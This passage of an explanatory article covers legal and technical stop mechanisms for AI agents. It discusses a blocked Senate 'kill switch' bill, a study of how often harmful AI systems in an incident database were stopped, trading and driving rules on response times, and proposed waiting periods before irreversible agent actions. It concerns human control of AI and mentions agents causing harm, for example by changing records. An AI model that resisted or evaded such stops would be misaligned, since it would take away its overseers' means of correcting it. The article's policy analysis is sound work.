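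Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to skip the usual steps and advance the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended rule could extend to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a program that checks prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy thought this would only cause delay. Paul's objection blocked the request, but the Senate can still take up the bill in the ordinary way.

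Two other House proposals address related problems. The Frontier Act would have the government license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and would let the commerce secretary intervene if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on September 9, would ask the US standards institute NIST to develop ways to find and control agents. The second proposal might help more with an agent like the one in the example, because a company can't stop an agent it doesn't know it has.

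### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

To find out whether the missing laws matter, Perez studied 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 to develop the method and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. Removing 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part left 1,213.

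In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The remaining 241 stops came from several sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Most of these stops are much slower than an emergency stop. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist posts, which counts as a stop. Only the 32 technical cut-offs, fewer than 3% of all incidents, acted inside the system in real time.

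Perez also asked whether someone could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126) was missing. Perez concludes that, for most harms, stopping AI is more a legal problem than a technical one.

For agents, the result is the opposite. In 30 of the 35 cases where a stop for an agent was possible but absent, technology was missing. However, the study also counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as agents, and only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, so the result is weak evidence about them.

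#### Limits of the study

The 80% figure describes the incidents in the database, not all AI faults. If an employee stops an agent before it does much harm, probably nobody reports it. The database also contains many deepfakes and false statements, which are a different problem from an agent that is still changing records.

The classification is uncertain. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop would have been possible in only 60%. Perez settled the disagreements by applying rules fixed beforehand and personally examining some cases. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed and changed the classification of five, so both models can make the same mistake.

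The finding that nothing stopped most of the systems is fairly robust. It holds for 83% of the 677 incidents that the models classified identically and that needed no correction. The split between legal and technical causes is less robust, because harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, was classified as a legal gap under one of the study's rules. Claude mentioned this rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 legal cases. Someone who thinks platforms mainly lack the technology to detect deepfakes could therefore arrive at a very different split.

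### Rules that set a time

Many AI laws contain time limits, but these apply to administrative steps that people take. California's AI Transparency Act gives a supplier 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can give a company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw a system that presents a risk. Governments can also act much faster without a special law. In June 2026, when the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company had 90 minutes, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites.

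Rules for particular industries come closer to requiring a response within seconds, which is what stopping an agent takes. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Their monitoring must also raise an alert within five seconds of the triggering event.

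The coverage is unusually clear because it includes every order that has not yet become a trade. The five seconds apply only to the alert, while the rule requires cancellation "immediately", without a number. Five seconds can also be too long. If Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew evenly, they would have reached about $12.5 million after five seconds, more than six times the account's limit. Even so, an alert then would have been far better than the 97 e-mails that nobody read.

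UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep to their lane without the driver's help. If the system can't continue, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows down and stops by itself, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the signal. The 10 seconds are a minimum meant to give the driver a fair chance to react, unlike the traders' five seconds, which are a maximum for the software.

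The trading rule sets a time for the warning, and the car rule sets a time for the driver's response. In each case, this is the step that regulators could define for a whole industry. Neither rule limits the time from a stop command to the last effect.

### Should the law set a fixed time?

The best argument for a fixed time is that anyone can test it. A company and a regulator can argue for months about whether a stop was "immediate" or came "as soon as practicable". If the law allows five seconds from the press to the agent's last change, they can press the button 300 times and check whether each stop met the limit. Buyers could also compare products, and suppliers would have a reason to build stops for the worst case instead of advertising a target.

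No single time limit suits all agents, or even all the work of one agent. Five seconds is enough for the records agent's ordinary corrections but not for its bulk changes. A fast stop can also cause harm. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Suppliers may also do only enough to meet the required number. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a policy research organisation, makes a broader version of this objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects companies to meet the legal standard and then stop competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. This second point is a strong argument against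 relying on government orders, but it doesn't apply to a rule that makes companies build and test their own stops. The first is harder to answer, though a weak minimum may still be better than the untested promises buyers get now.

A law could instead prescribe how companies work out the time, much as ISO 13855 does for positioning safeguards on machines. It could require a company to state how much damage it can tolerate, how fast its agent can cause it, and the longest time from the stop command to the last effect. An independent tester would then measure the result. Under Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, developers must already state how long it takes for a rollback, or for switching off a feature, to reach every place where the system is in use. No outsider enforces this internal policy, but it shows that a large company thinks such figures can be produced.

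Fixed times make more sense as delays before irreversible actions. Perez proposes that the law require a waiting period for certain transfers, deletions and messages, during which an authorised person could cancel them. The same period can protect against both slow and fast agents. Railway, for example, now waits 48 hours before it destroys deleted data. The requirement would need exceptions for cases when waiting is dangerous, such as an urgent payment to a hospital.
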